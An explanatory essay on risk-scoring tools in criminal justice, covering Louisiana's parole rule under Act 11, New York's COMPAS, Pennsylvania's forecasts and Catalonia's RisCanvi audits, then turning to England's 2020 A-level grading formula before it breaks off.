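Calvin Alexander was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences, and the parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him in New Orleans. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible under the rule.

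Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and he had violated an earlier parole, connected with a 1994 conviction for drug possession, by drinking and staying out after curfew. If the formula considers current age at all, that did not lower his score enough. He compared the score to "walking into a brick wall" in answers to ProPublica, which he dictated to another prisoner because he cannot read or write.

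Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history. In 2012 a court sentenced him to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun. He had twice had his parole revoked, and prison staff had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. But Allen got his hearing in 2021. The warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes even after they could no longer shorten his sentence.

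A board member, Alvin Roche', asked Allen whether the score might be wrong and whether he could prove it. Allen said he could. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not broken the terms of his parole.

The two cases are most useful for comparing the procedures. In 2021 somebody could bring up a fact that the formula had left out, and the board could act on it. A warden who wanted to say the same things about Alexander would have had no hearing to say them at. Allen's success does not prove that the score was wrong, because a person rated moderate risk can still stay out of trouble, and ProPublica might not have chosen him if he had gone back to prison. Nobody can know how Alexander would have fared.

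Former board members told ProPublica that some of their colleagues had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, cared more about what a prisoner had accomplished than about the score. Under the old system, a moderate-risk prisoner's chances depended partly on who was on the panel.

### How much of the fall the score explains

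About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high risk rating. Many of them were ineligible for parole anyway, so this figure overstates how many lost a chance of it. The parole board confirmed to ProPublica that at least 70 hearings were cancelled between 1 August and 13 December 2024 because of the score. This is a better measure of the direct effect, but it leaves out people who would have become eligible later and never received a hearing date.

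Paroles fell much further than that. The table compares the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after. The earlier figures come from a later ProPublica analysis, and the recent ones from the board's annual report.

| | 2022 and 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 734 |
| Paroles granted | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 25% |

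ProPublica gives 714 hearings for the later period, but the board's yearly totals of 343 and 391 add up to 734. Either way, paroles fell by 78%.

The board heard fewer people and refused a larger share of them. If it had still granted parole in 48% of cases, 734 hearings would have produced about 353 paroles. Fewer hearings would account for the drop from 858 paroles to 353, and the higher refusal rate for the drop from 353 to 185. The score rule works mainly by preventing hearings, so it can't easily explain the higher refusal rate.

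The low-score requirement does not explain the whole drop in parole hearings. Act 11 also tripled how long prisoners must keep a clean record and made many refused applicants wait longer to apply again. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, told ProPublica that a 2017 law had made more people eligible for parole, and that hearings naturally declined once the board had dealt with their cases. According to the annual report, the share of prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43% in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025, which the board says has made its cases more complex and higher-risk.

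The timing also suggests that much of the fall had other causes. Corrections department data show 32 paroles a month in 2023 and six a month after the new rules took effect in August 2024. But the board granted only 71 paroles in all of 2024, or about six a month. Unless the department and the board count paroles differently, most of the fall had happened by the first half of the year, before the cancellations began.

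Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. Two of them, Carolyn Stapleton and Steve Prator, have voted for parole in about 21% of cases. Sheryl Ranatza, the chair at the time and an appointee of Landry's Democratic predecessor, did so nearly twice as often. When a vote must be unanimous, a single member can block parole.

Tyrone Charles had a parole hearing in July 2025, after serving three decades of a 50-year sentence for an armed robbery he committed at about 20. He presumably had a low-risk rating, since a hearing requires one. He apologised to his victim, and the head of a local charity promised him housing and work. Two panel members voted to release him, and Prator voted no.

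His case weakens the argument that the score makes parole more consistent. The formula gives identical records the same score, but Louisiana uses that score only to turn people away, and those who pass still depend on which members hear their case.

### The case for the law

The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, defended it mainly on grounds of efficiency. He told a Senate committee that the board received so many unrealistic petitions that it was not giving priority to the prisoners who most deserved release. ProPublica replied that, according to the board's figures, the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

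A shrinking caseload is weak support for the claim that the board was overloaded, although a board can hear fewer cases and still have a long queue. If the problem was the order of hearings, the board could have heard low-risk prisoners first and the others later. McMath did not answer ProPublica's questions about the effects of his legislation.

Landry's own argument was about safety. He told legislators that prisons were releasing violent people who had not reformed and who came back "again and again". The board's figures suggest otherwise, at least for parole. Over five years, about 23% of the people it released returned to custody, compared with nearly twice that share of all released prisoners. This suggests that the boards of those years were reasonably good at picking people who were likely to succeed, even though they could release people with moderate scores. Because the boards tried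 to pick such people, the figures do not prove that parole itself prevents crime.

A prisoner whose risk score is too high for parole may still leave early. Many prisoners earn "good time", which is time off the sentence for good behaviour, and the state must release them on the earlier date. The board has started to review the risk information on prisoners who are due for this mandatory release but ineligible for parole because of their score. It does this to set suitable conditions of supervision, and cannot stop the release. For these prisoners, the low-risk rule postpones release and removes the hearing at which the board would have considered whether they were ready.

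### The federal score, which prisoners can improve

The federal prison system also uses a risk score for early release, but its rules are more flexible. Congress abolished parole for federal offences committed from November 1987 onwards, but under the First Step Act of 2018 many federal prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes and activities. The credits can move them sooner to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. Whether they can use the credits depends on their score on the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN).

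PATTERN counts criminal history and age, as most such tools do. It also counts disciplinary offences during the current sentence, completed programmes and drug treatment, and the prison service reassesses people periodically, so prisoners can lower their scores. But age and past record still count heavily, and some people cannot lower their scores enough however many courses they complete.

The cut-offs resemble Louisiana's. To use credits for home confinement or a halfway house, a prisoner normally needs a minimum or low rating at the last two assessments. Moving to supervised release up to 12 months early requires a minimum or low rating at the latest assessment. But a prisoner with a higher score can still earn credits and can petition the warden for a transfer to home confinement or a halfway house. The warden may approve the transfer after finding that the prisoner would not be a danger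 to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower the risk and is unlikely to reoffend. Alexander could have made a similar argument, but Act 11 contains no such exception.

Prisoners who can improve their score may still get an unfair one. In its 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, found that PATTERN overestimated the general reoffending of many black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, and underestimated the violent reoffending of some prisoners from minority groups. The First Step Act requires regular revalidation of PATTERN, so outsiders can at least debate figures like these. Section 15:574.2 does not require similar revalidation of TIGER.

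### Whether the rule is constitutional

No court appears to have ruled on Louisiana's low-risk condition. The most promising challenge rests on the constitutional ban on *ex post facto* laws, which stops a state from increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the rule appears to do this, because people have traditionally regarded the chance of parole as part of the sentence. When Alexander was sentenced, a moderate score did not bar a prisoner from a hearing.

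A harsher parole rule does not always break the ban. In *California Department of Corrections v. Morales* (1995) and *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court asked whether longer gaps between parole hearings created a significant risk of longer imprisonment. The Court did not strike down either rule, partly because officials could still hold an earlier hearing for a prisoner whose prospects had improved. Louisiana's rule looks harsher on this point, because officials cannot make an exception for a prisoner with a moderate score.

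The state could reasonably reply that parole was always discretionary, that moderate-risk prisoners already needed a unanimous vote, and that some board members routinely refused them. A prisoner would have to show that he had lost a real chance of release, not just a theoretical one. Allen's case would help show this, as would figures on how many people with moderate scores won parole before 2024.

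Prisoners have one modestly encouraging precedent. Texas had increased the share of board members who must vote for parole and applied the change to people already in prison. A prisoner named Kyles, who had twice won two of the first three votes but not the larger majority, sued. According to Prison Legal News' *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in 2007 that his claim was not frivolous. This means only that the trial judge should not have dismissed the case at the outset. The Fifth Circuit's decisions also bind federal trial courts in Louisiana.

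A claim that the procedure is unfair would probably be weaker. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees due process before a state takes away a person's liberty, but in *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979) the Supreme Court held that prisoners have no constitutional right to parole. A state's law can create a protected expectation of release, as Nebraska's did by telling the parole board to release eligible prisoners unless certain reasons applied. Even then, the Court required little more than a chance to be heard and an explanation for a refusal. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) it held that federal courts should check only whether California prisoners had received that chance and explanation, not whether the parole decision was right.

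Alexander did not get a chance to be heard, but the wording of Louisiana's law gives prisoners little basis for a due process claim. It lists conditions that must be met before a panel may grant parole and never requires the panel to grant it. Under Act 11, even a favourable decision gives a prisoner no right to release until he has left custody. A court could well conclude that Louisiana has created no expectation of release that due process would protect. A prisoner whose score rests on a clerical error might have a more sympathetic case, since section 15:574.2 provides no way to contest a rating.

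The best-known American ruling on risk scores, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns sentencing. Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other grounds for it. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must receive written warnings about the tool's limits, including that it describes groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.

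*Loomis* does not bind Louisiana, and a court might treat parole differently because the prisoner has already received a lawful sentence. But the main question in a parole case is also whether the prisoner can live safely under supervision. Louisiana lets a moderate score decide that question before the board has met the prisoner, while Wisconsin forbids judges to let the score decide it.

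## New York and Catalonia, where a score advises and people decide

New York's parole board must consult a risk score, but it may release a prisoner whose score is high and refuse one whose score is low. The state legislature introduced the requirement in 2011. According to *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022), the legislature wanted the board to look at rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, because members tended to concentrate on the original crime. The board adopted a version of COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in *Loomis*, made for people leaving prison.

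*Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (Platkin, 2023), a court judgment, describes what little the public knows about this version. Software turns questionnaire answers into scores for the risk of a violent felony, of any arrest and of absconding. It also scores needs, such as money, work and family support. It then compares the prisoner with a reference group whose reoffending the company already knows, and assigns one of ten bands, which correspond to low, medium or high.

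State rules require the scores to "guide" the board without fixing how much they count. In *Matter of Linares* (2015), a New York Court of Appeals case, a prisoner's lawyer complained that board members could use COMPAS however they wished. The board now has to explain in writing any refusal that goes against the score, according to *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* in San Quentin News. This gives some protection to prisoners with low scores but none to those with high scores, because refusing them agrees with the score.

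Even the protection for low scores is limited. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) examined transcripts of hearings at which the board refused parole. In 90% of them, the original crime was at least part of the reason for refusal, and Laqueur and Copus note that most of the prisoners had low COMPAS scores. The sample contained only refusals, so it cannot show how often a low score helps.

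Courts occasionally overturn the parole board's decisions. New York Appellate Digest's *Denial of parole was irrational, Supreme Court reversed (Second Dept)* describes a man who, at 17, murdered a 14-year-old acquaintance. He earned three college degrees in prison and had a low COMPAS risk score, and an appeal court found the board's refusal to release him irrational. But the court stressed that its power to review the board is narrow.

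### Glenn Rodriguez's high score

Glenn Rodriguez was 16 when police arrested him over the armed robbery of a car dealership in which an employee died. A court convicted him of second-degree murder. Wexler (2017), in *Code of silence*, writes that 26 years later he was a model of rehabilitation. The parole board still refused to release him, and an opinion piece in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm involving AI, blames the refusal on a high COMPAS score.

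The score may not have been the only reason the board refused him. The board was free to release him, and it has refused many people with low scores because of their crimes. But his high score gave the members a reason to refuse him that he could not properly answer.

Like other New York prisoners, Rodriguez could tell the panel about his record, point out a wrong answer on the questionnaire, apply again within two years and ask a court to review the refusal. Calvin Alexander in Louisiana never got to appear before a panel. But Rodriguez could not find out how the answers produced his score, because the company treats the formula as a trade secret.

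Not having the formula matters most when an answer is wrong. Suppose an assessor mistakenly records that a prisoner has a serious disciplinary problem. If that answer hardly affects the total, correcting it will change nothing. If it moves him from the third band to the eighth, it may be the reason he was denied release. Without the formula, he can show that the answer was wrong but not that it made a difference.

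In 2022 Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham University, asked the corrections department for the formula's weights, the boundaries of the bands, the reference group and any studies of the tool's accuracy in New York. The department refused, and in 2023 Judge Platkin upheld the refusal after reading 326 pages of records in private. The judge reasoned that a rival could use the records to copy the product cheaply, and that any exception for parole would have to come from the legislature. Rayner had argued that nobody had published a study validating this version of COMPAS in New York. Outsiders therefore can't check its accuracy, just as they can't check TIGER's.

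### How well the board chose

A prisoner like Rodriguez might well prefer a board that used no score. The strongest evidence against leaving the decision to people comes from Rodriguez's own board. Laqueur and Copus built their own risk model and used it to assess whom that board had released.

The researchers studied black, Hispanic and white men who had parole hearings between 2012 and 2015. The board granted release in just under 20% of the cases it heard. They linked the hearings to state arrest records and trained their model on the 4,168 men released on parole. The model used 91 facts, including age, sentence, time in prison and previous arrests, to forecast whether a man would be arrested within three years, and whether he would be arrested for a violent felony. It combines several statistical methods and gives more weight to those that predict best on cases held back from training.

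One measure of such a model is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen man who was arrested again than to a randomly chosen man who was not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model scored 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for violent felonies, which is good by the standards of the field.

The risk forecasts for the men the board had refused looked much like those for the men it had released. If the board had been choosing mainly by risk, the refused men should have had clearly higher forecasts. Laqueur and Copus then ranked everyone by forecast risk and worked out what would have happened if the board had released the lowest-risk men first.

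### The men who stayed in prison

The problem with this is that the model was trained only on men who were released, since nobody can see whether a man in prison would have offended outside. Suppose two men have identical records, but one tells the board that he intends to find the witness who testified against him. The board sensibly keeps him in prison. It releases the other, who stays out of trouble, and a model trained on such cases will rate both men as safe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

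Laqueur and Copus first looked for signs that the board was acting on hidden facts of this kind. They trained another model to predict the board's decisions and applied it to 3,642 people whom the board had refused and then heard again before the end of 2015. Based on their records, the model predicted an average 20% chance of parole at the earlier hearing. If something outside the records had counted heavily against these people, the board should have released far fewer than 20% the second time. It released 24%. They might have changed between hearings, but the earlier predictions also matched the later results fairly well across the whole range, which would be an odd coincidence if such changes were masking the effect of hidden facts.

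That still doesn't show how dangerous the refused men were. To find out, the researchers looked at 6,784 people who never got parole and left prison when their sentences ran out. The model's forecasts for arrests of any kind were about right, but it underestimated the risk of violent felonies, forecasting 9% when the true figure was 11.7%. These people typically left about nine months after their last hearing, at an average age of 38, well past the peak years for crime, so they probably hadn't become much less dangerous since the board refused them.

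A change at the board allowed a further check of the model's forecasts. In 2017, after critical press coverage and the appointment of six new members, the release rate rose to 31%. Presumably, the old board would have kept many of these people in prison. The model forecast that 15% of everyone released in 2017 would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the extra releases account for the whole gap, the risk among those extra people was about 50% higher than forecast. For violent felony arrests, the forecast and the result were both about 3%.

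So the board seems to know a little that the records don't contain. To be safe, Laqueur and Copus repeated their calculations assuming that the refused men were up to twice as risky as the model predicted. The table gives the results for 2015.

| | The board's choices | Choosing by risk, forecasts correct | Choosing by risk, refused men twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number released: any arrest within three years | 33% | 10% | 17% |
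| Same number released: violent felony arrest | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Same arrest rates: share of prisoners released | 20% | 80% | 49% |

Even on the pessimistic assumption, the board could have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rate, though the number of arrests would have risen. If the board releases 200 of every 1,000 prisoners who have hearings, an arrest rate of 33% means 66 people are arrested. If it releases 490 at the same rate, about 162 are arrested. Some of the additional 96 would have been arrested anyway after leaving prison later, but others might not have been. The public might object to the higher total even if each release were as safe as before.

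The board's hearings also seem to have achieved a fairly small reduction in risk compared with releasing everyone. Of the people the board released between 2012 and 2015, 31% were arrested within three years. Laqueur and Copus estimate that releasing everyone would have raised that rate to 35%, and the rate for violent felonies from 6.9% to 8%. Correcting for the model's underestimate of violence among people who were refused release would raise the 8% to roughly 10%.

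### Why the researchers would keep the board

Laqueur and Copus built their model to measure how far the board's decisions depart from risk, and they do not suggest letting it decide. Risk is only one of the things New York allows the board to consider. A member who refuses to release a murderer because 15 years seems too little punishment for taking a life has not made a forecasting error, and the model cannot take that reason into account.

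The results suggest that reasons of this kind mattered a great deal. Only about 1% of those released after second-degree murder were arrested for violence, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. The board seems to have demanded much stronger evidence of safety from murderers than from burglars. It still released some murderers, who made up 18% of the people it paroled and 13% of its refusals. Members may have had retribution in mind, and they may also have feared the headlines if a murderer they released killed again. They were also short of time, with caseloads that sometimes exceeded 1,000 per member.

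The researchers can't tell how much of the gap comes from poor forecasting and how much from other aims. Members who judge risk badly need a better score or more willingness to use the one they have, but members who are punishing the crime would probably ignore a better score too. Members already had COMPAS during the years of the study, so the results are evidence against this combination of people and score, not just against unaided judgement.

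In every year from 2012 to 2018, the board paroled white men at a higher rate than black or Hispanic men. Laqueur and Copus estimate that it could have removed these differences while still choosing whom to release by risk, and released almost as many people. The model used race as a predictor, which the board may not lawfully do, but leaving race out produced similar results. These findings weaken the common assumption that human discretion protects minorities from statistical bias, at least if somebody designs the statistical rule with equality in mind.

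They also raise the more radical possibility of abolishing discretionary parole and releasing people at the end of the minimum sentence. This would remove the unreliable human decision without replacing it with a computer. Most prisoners in England and Wales already leave in roughly this way.

### What forecasts changed in Pennsylvania

In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) measured whether parole board members change their decisions when they see a forecast. This was possible because Pennsylvania introduced its forecasts in a somewhat disorderly way.

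The state looked for better ways to assess risk after people on parole killed two police officers in 2008. Researchers developed a model that classified each prisoner as likely to be arrested for a violent crime, likely to be arrested for another crime, or unlikely to be arrested. It also rated the reliability of each forecast as low, medium or high, depending on how consistently the model reached the same answer.

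Between July and December 2012, only some cases had a forecast ready in time for the hearing. This seemed to depend mostly on dates and paperwork, so Berk could compare cases with and without forecasts almost as if they had been assigned at random. The two groups were similar in age, earlier arrests and behaviour in prison. But staff had given priority to people imprisoned for violence, who made up 54% of the cases with forecasts and 34% of those without, so Berk reported results for violent and nonviolent offenders separately.

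The table covers prisoners at their first hearing whose forecasts had high reliability.

| Imprisoned for | Forecast | Paroled when members had no forecast | Paroled when members had the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
| Nonviolent crime | Other arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Nonviolent crime | No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Violent crime | Violent arrest | 40% | 41% |
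| Violent crime | Other arrest | 47% | 45% |
| Violent crime | No arrest | 58% | 60% |

The large change is in the top row. Members had little reason to expect violence from somebody with no violent conviction, so they evidently learned something new when the model forecast it. They were already wary of violent offenders, so the same forecast made no difference for that group. Where reliability was only medium, though, a forecast of violence reduced parole for violent offenders from 61% to 43%.

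Overall, the board paroled 62% of first-time applicants without forecasts and 58% with them. Berk considers this difference too small to matter much. The larger number of violent offenders in the forecast group could explain about half of it, since the board paroled them about ten percentage points less often. The forecasts mainly changed which applicants the board paroled. Berk concludes from a separate comparison that the forecasts probably reduced later arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

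This is encouraging for advisory scores. Members took the forecasts into account but did not always follow them, and still paroled 39% of the nonviolent offenders for whom the model predicted violence with the most confidence. But the study covers a trial period, when members were still learning to use the forecasts and may have paid them unusual attention. The study also came from the project that developed the forecasts, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

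### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Catalonia, a region of Spain that runs its own prisons, has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It estimates five risks: that a prisoner will harm himself, be violent in prison, break the terms of the sentence (for instance by not returning from leave), reoffend violently, or reoffend at all.

Staff normally reassess each prisoner every six months. They begin with ten factors, such as past violence, drug or alcohol problems and family support, which give a low or high result. Prisoners with a high result then go through the full version, which has 43 factors and a structured interview. Violent offenders go straight to the full version. *RisCanvi* (Pascual, 2021), an article in El País, lists some of the 43 factors, including education, intelligence, impulsivity, criminality among the prisoner's associates and the distance between home and prison. The full version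 gives a low, medium or high result for each risk. Age, sex and nationality also affect the calculation.

*Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research's audit for the Catalan justice department, gives a worked example of how the short version forecasts violence in prison. A convicted prisoner starts at −3 points. The short version adds 3 points each for a history of violence, bad behaviour in prison, and a drug or alcohol problem, and 2 for lack of money. The cut-off for high risk is 5. A convicted man with a violent past and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low. If he also had a drug problem, he would score 5 and reach the cut-off.

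This is far more open than COMPAS. A prisoner who saw the table could check the sum and work out which answer to dispute. He could also see that poverty counts against him, and might reasonably find that unfair. But few prisoners seem to know much about RisCanvi, and the authorities had not published the code at the time of the audit.

The results affect decisions about temporary leave, transfers between prisons and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 staff worked with the tool, some 100 of them as "validators", who confirm or change the risk level. The prison's professional team includes the result in its report to the judge who decides on parole. A high risk level does not rule out release. A prison service psychologist told Pascual that it may instead lead to shorter leave or an electronic tag.

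### What the auditors found

Dribia Data Research found AUCs between 0.65 and 0.68 for reoffending after release, a little below the figures the report gives for COMPAS and England's OASys. The cut-offs are set so that few people are rated high risk. The audit's error rates for the full version imply that, out of 1,000 people released, about 325 reoffended, and RisCanvi had rated only 61 of them, fewer than a fifth, high risk. It had also given that rating to 43 of the 675 who did not reoffend, so about 59% of its high ratings were right.

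Many of them had a medium rating, which is also a kind of warning. In *I Jornadas de Investigación en Criminología* (Aebi, Andrés Pueyo and colleagues, 2025), Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped to create RisCanvi, gives figures for people who returned to prison. High ratings alone identified 22% of them. Including medium ratings raised this to 48%, but it also raised the share of other people wrongly flagged from 6% to 20%. This is the same trade-off as in the invented parole example.

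Pascual and AlgorithmWatch both misreported an official study from 2014. They wrote that 77% of prisoners rated medium or high went on to reoffend, but the 77% is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated medium or high. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong, which contradicts its first claim. If 110 of 1,000 prisoners reoffend, the tool rates about 85 of them medium or high. It also gives those ratings to 43% of the other 890, or about 383 people, so only 18% of the prisoners it rates medium or high reoffend. Newspaper readers probably came away with the 77%, although the 18% is what a prisoner with a medium rating would want to know.

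Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The short version was worse at spotting the risk of self-harm in women, foreigners and people under 30. It also failed to identify any of the prisoners who later broke the terms of their sentence.

Experts had chosen the weights for three of the five risks in 2010, and nobody had fully revised them since. The code had no documentation, and changing it depended on one consultant at an outside company. For one risk, the cut-off was 0.97 in the code but 3.20 in the written description. Dribia recommended a newer machine learning model, or at least a review of the cut-offs. It also recommended making the code public and reporting on accuracy and bias every six months.

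Another audit in 2024, *Automating (In)Justice* by the algorithm-auditing company Eticas, was harsher. It describes an attempt to reverse-engineer the tool from outside. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that Eticas interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analysed data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable, that prisoners did not know about it, and that many staff did not trust it and had no training in how it worked. Andrés Pueyo replied that the tool had changed considerably since 2015. That is a fair objection to the statistics, and Dribia dealt with it by applying the current formulas to the old cases, but his reply does not address the complaints about training and trust.

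The justice department told Ara in 2025 that it was recalibrating RisCanvi and hoped to finish that year (*A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had*). It is unclear whether it did. The 2026 budget of the Generalitat de Catalunya, the regional government, still includes a target for the share of prisoners with a valid RisCanvi assessment. In 2024 about 82% of classified prisoners had one.

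### When staff hardly ever disagree

Jordi Camps, the official in charge of rehabilitation, told Pascual that staff change the RisCanvi result in 1% of cases. He told AlgorithmWatch that the result matches the validators' decision at least 95% of the time. Neither number comes from published statistics. In 2024 the head of Eticas told Desmarais that there were no data on how staff handle the tool's suggestions.

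Both figures concern the risk level, not release. Staff can keep a rating at "high" and still recommend leave with a tag, and a judge can disagree with them. The score may therefore affect release less than the 1% figure suggests. To find out, one would need to know how often prisoners with each rating get leave or parole.

Staff may have good reason to change few ratings, so the low number of changes doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping the results. By Dribia's error rates, about 307 of every 1,000 ratings for general reoffending turn out wrong, if medium counts as low, and staff change perhaps ten. But a psychologist who can't tell in advance which ratings are wrong does better to leave them all alone, even if the tool is mediocre. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same 43 facts predict about as well as the formula.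 Staff who have no further information therefore have little reason to overrule it.

Staff also influence the result before the computer produces it. They decide whether a prisoner counts as impulsive or has family support. An assessor who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may, without meaning to cheat, answer the doubtful questions accordingly. The result then matches the assessor's opinion partly because that opinion went into it. In that case, a low rate of changes would not mean that staff had used little judgement.

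Other evidence points towards automation bias. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that Spanish risk tools have led professionals to disregard their own judgement. In the Eticas interviews, many staff distrusted RisCanvi, yet staff almost never change its results, so those who distrust it are probably not agreeing out of conviction. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza also reports that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter on their own, some of them must be deferring to the tool. That may benefit prisoners, but it would still mean that human review is weaker than it looks.

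Lack of time is a less convincing explanation in Catalonia than in New York. About 6,800 prisoners had assessments at the end of 2024. If each were assessed twice a year, 100 validators would each review about 136 assessments a year, or fewer than three a week, though they also have other work. Fear of blame may matter more. An official who lowers a rating must answer for it if the prisoner reoffends, whereas one who accepts the computer's result can say they followed the protocol.

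An experiment with a machine learning version of RisCanvi comes closer to separating these explanations. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked professionals and laypeople to predict reoffending. As Aebi and colleagues describe it, participants first made their own prediction, then saw the computer's and could revise theirs. Most moved their predictions closer to the computer's and became more accurate. The professionals did better than the laypeople, and they rejected the idea of full automation.

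This shows that the advice helped on average, but not whether participants noticed when it was bad, which is what human review is for. To test that, researchers could include some deliberately wrong scores and count how many people correct them. They would have to use invented cases, since nobody should plant errors in a real prisoner's file.

Real records could show more about whether staff change too few of the computer's ratings. One test is whether the ratings they change turn out more accurate than the originals. If so, the staff know something useful, and changing 1% may be too few; if the changes make the ratings worse, the staff are right to make so few. This comparison needs care, because a high rating can bring extra supervision that prevents the offence it forecast. The switch to new formulas in June 2019 offers another test. Some prisoners' ratings changed only because the formula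 did, not because they had become safer or more dangerous, so validators with views of their own should have objected to some of those changes. For new cases, the prison service could have staff enter their own rating before the computer displays one, as the participants in the experiment did.

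## The A-level grades calculated in England in 2020

In England in the summer of 2020, teachers judged their pupils first, and a formula then changed about 41% of the A-level grades they had given. In Catalonia, the computer produces its result first, and staff almost never change it.

Most English applicants to university take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects, graded from A* to E, with U for a fail. Most university offers are conditional on the results. A history course, for example, might require an A and two Bs. When results come out in August, the university confirms the places of applicants who got the required grades and may turn away those who fell short, even by one grade in one subject.

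On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of coronavirus. Pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, and ministers wanted the national spread of grades to be similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, designed the method, and the exam boards applied it. According to Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), schools had to send a grade for every pupil in every subject and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual asked for the ranking because research suggests that people compare pupils with each other more accurately than they forecast grades. Of the two, the calculation for large classes used only the ranking.

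### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

The calculation started with the school's results in the subject, usually over three years. In the technical report's worked example, six of 89 past pupils (6.7%) got an A*.

This year's class might be stronger or weaker than its predecessors, so Ofqual next compared their results at GCSE, the exams pupils take at about 16. It sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade and tabulated how each band had done in the A-level subject. In the example table, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 9.2% of the second band and 0.5% of the fifth. The table predicts an A* for 5.2% of the school's past pupils and 6.5% of the current class. The current class looks slightly stronger, so its share of A*s should rise by about 1.3 percentage points.

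Some pupils have no GCSE record, which makes the comparison less reliable, and the formula shrinks the adjustment to allow for that:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past pupils who reached the grade, p is the share the national table predicts for those pupils, and q is the share it predicts for the current class. The proportion of pupils with a GCSE record is r, measured in the past group or the current class, whichever is lower. In the example, 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) gives about 7.9%.

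Because the formula uses only the difference between q and p, it carries forward any tendency of a school's pupils to do better or worse than the national table predicts. A school that usually falls short keeps that disadvantage even if it has just replaced a poor teacher.

The exam boards then used the teachers' ranking to assign the grades in this distribution to pupils. In a class of 35, 7.9% is closest to three pupils, so the top three got an A*, the next five an A, and so on. Finally, the boards gave each pupil a notional mark, spacing pupils out within each grade, and shifted the grade boundaries nationally until the country's results matched a national prediction. This changed grades only for pupils close to a boundary.

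### A class of 20 with no A* to give

Suppose a school has entered 60 pupils for a subject over three years, all from the fifth band at GCSE. Six got an A and none got an A*. This year's class has 19 pupils from the fifth band and one from the top band. The teacher ranks the pupil from the top band first and expects her to get an A*. Every pupil has a GCSE record, so r is 1. The calculation below uses figures from the technical report's example table.

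| | A* | A or better |
|---|---|---|
| School's past results (c) | 0% | 10% |
| National prediction for past pupils (p) | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| National prediction for this class (q) | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Adjusted distribution (P) | 1.8% | 13.6% |

An A* share of 1.8% in a class of 20 is about a third of a pupil. The formula places the top-ranked pupil at 2.5%, the middle of the top 5%, so the share would have to reach 2.5% for her to get an A*. She gets an A instead. Her GCSE results have already raised the share as much as one pupil's results can, but it is still too low because the school's past A* share is zero.

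The top-ranked pupil's good results at 16 do help the pupil ranked third, who gets an A because those results raise the number of As in the class from two to three.

The national adjustment might have raised her grade to an A*. An A* starts at 600 marks on the notional scale and she has about 594, so a small drop in the national boundary would have been enough, but nobody would have lowered it for her sake. In the national table, an A is the most likely single grade for a student in the top band, so it is not an absurd forecast for her. But it is hard to defend the fact that nobody had to consider whether her teacher had good reason to expect more.

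### Why small classes did better

Past results say very little about a class of four. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each group by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry, an average that stays low if either number is low:

H = 2 / (1/current + 1/past)

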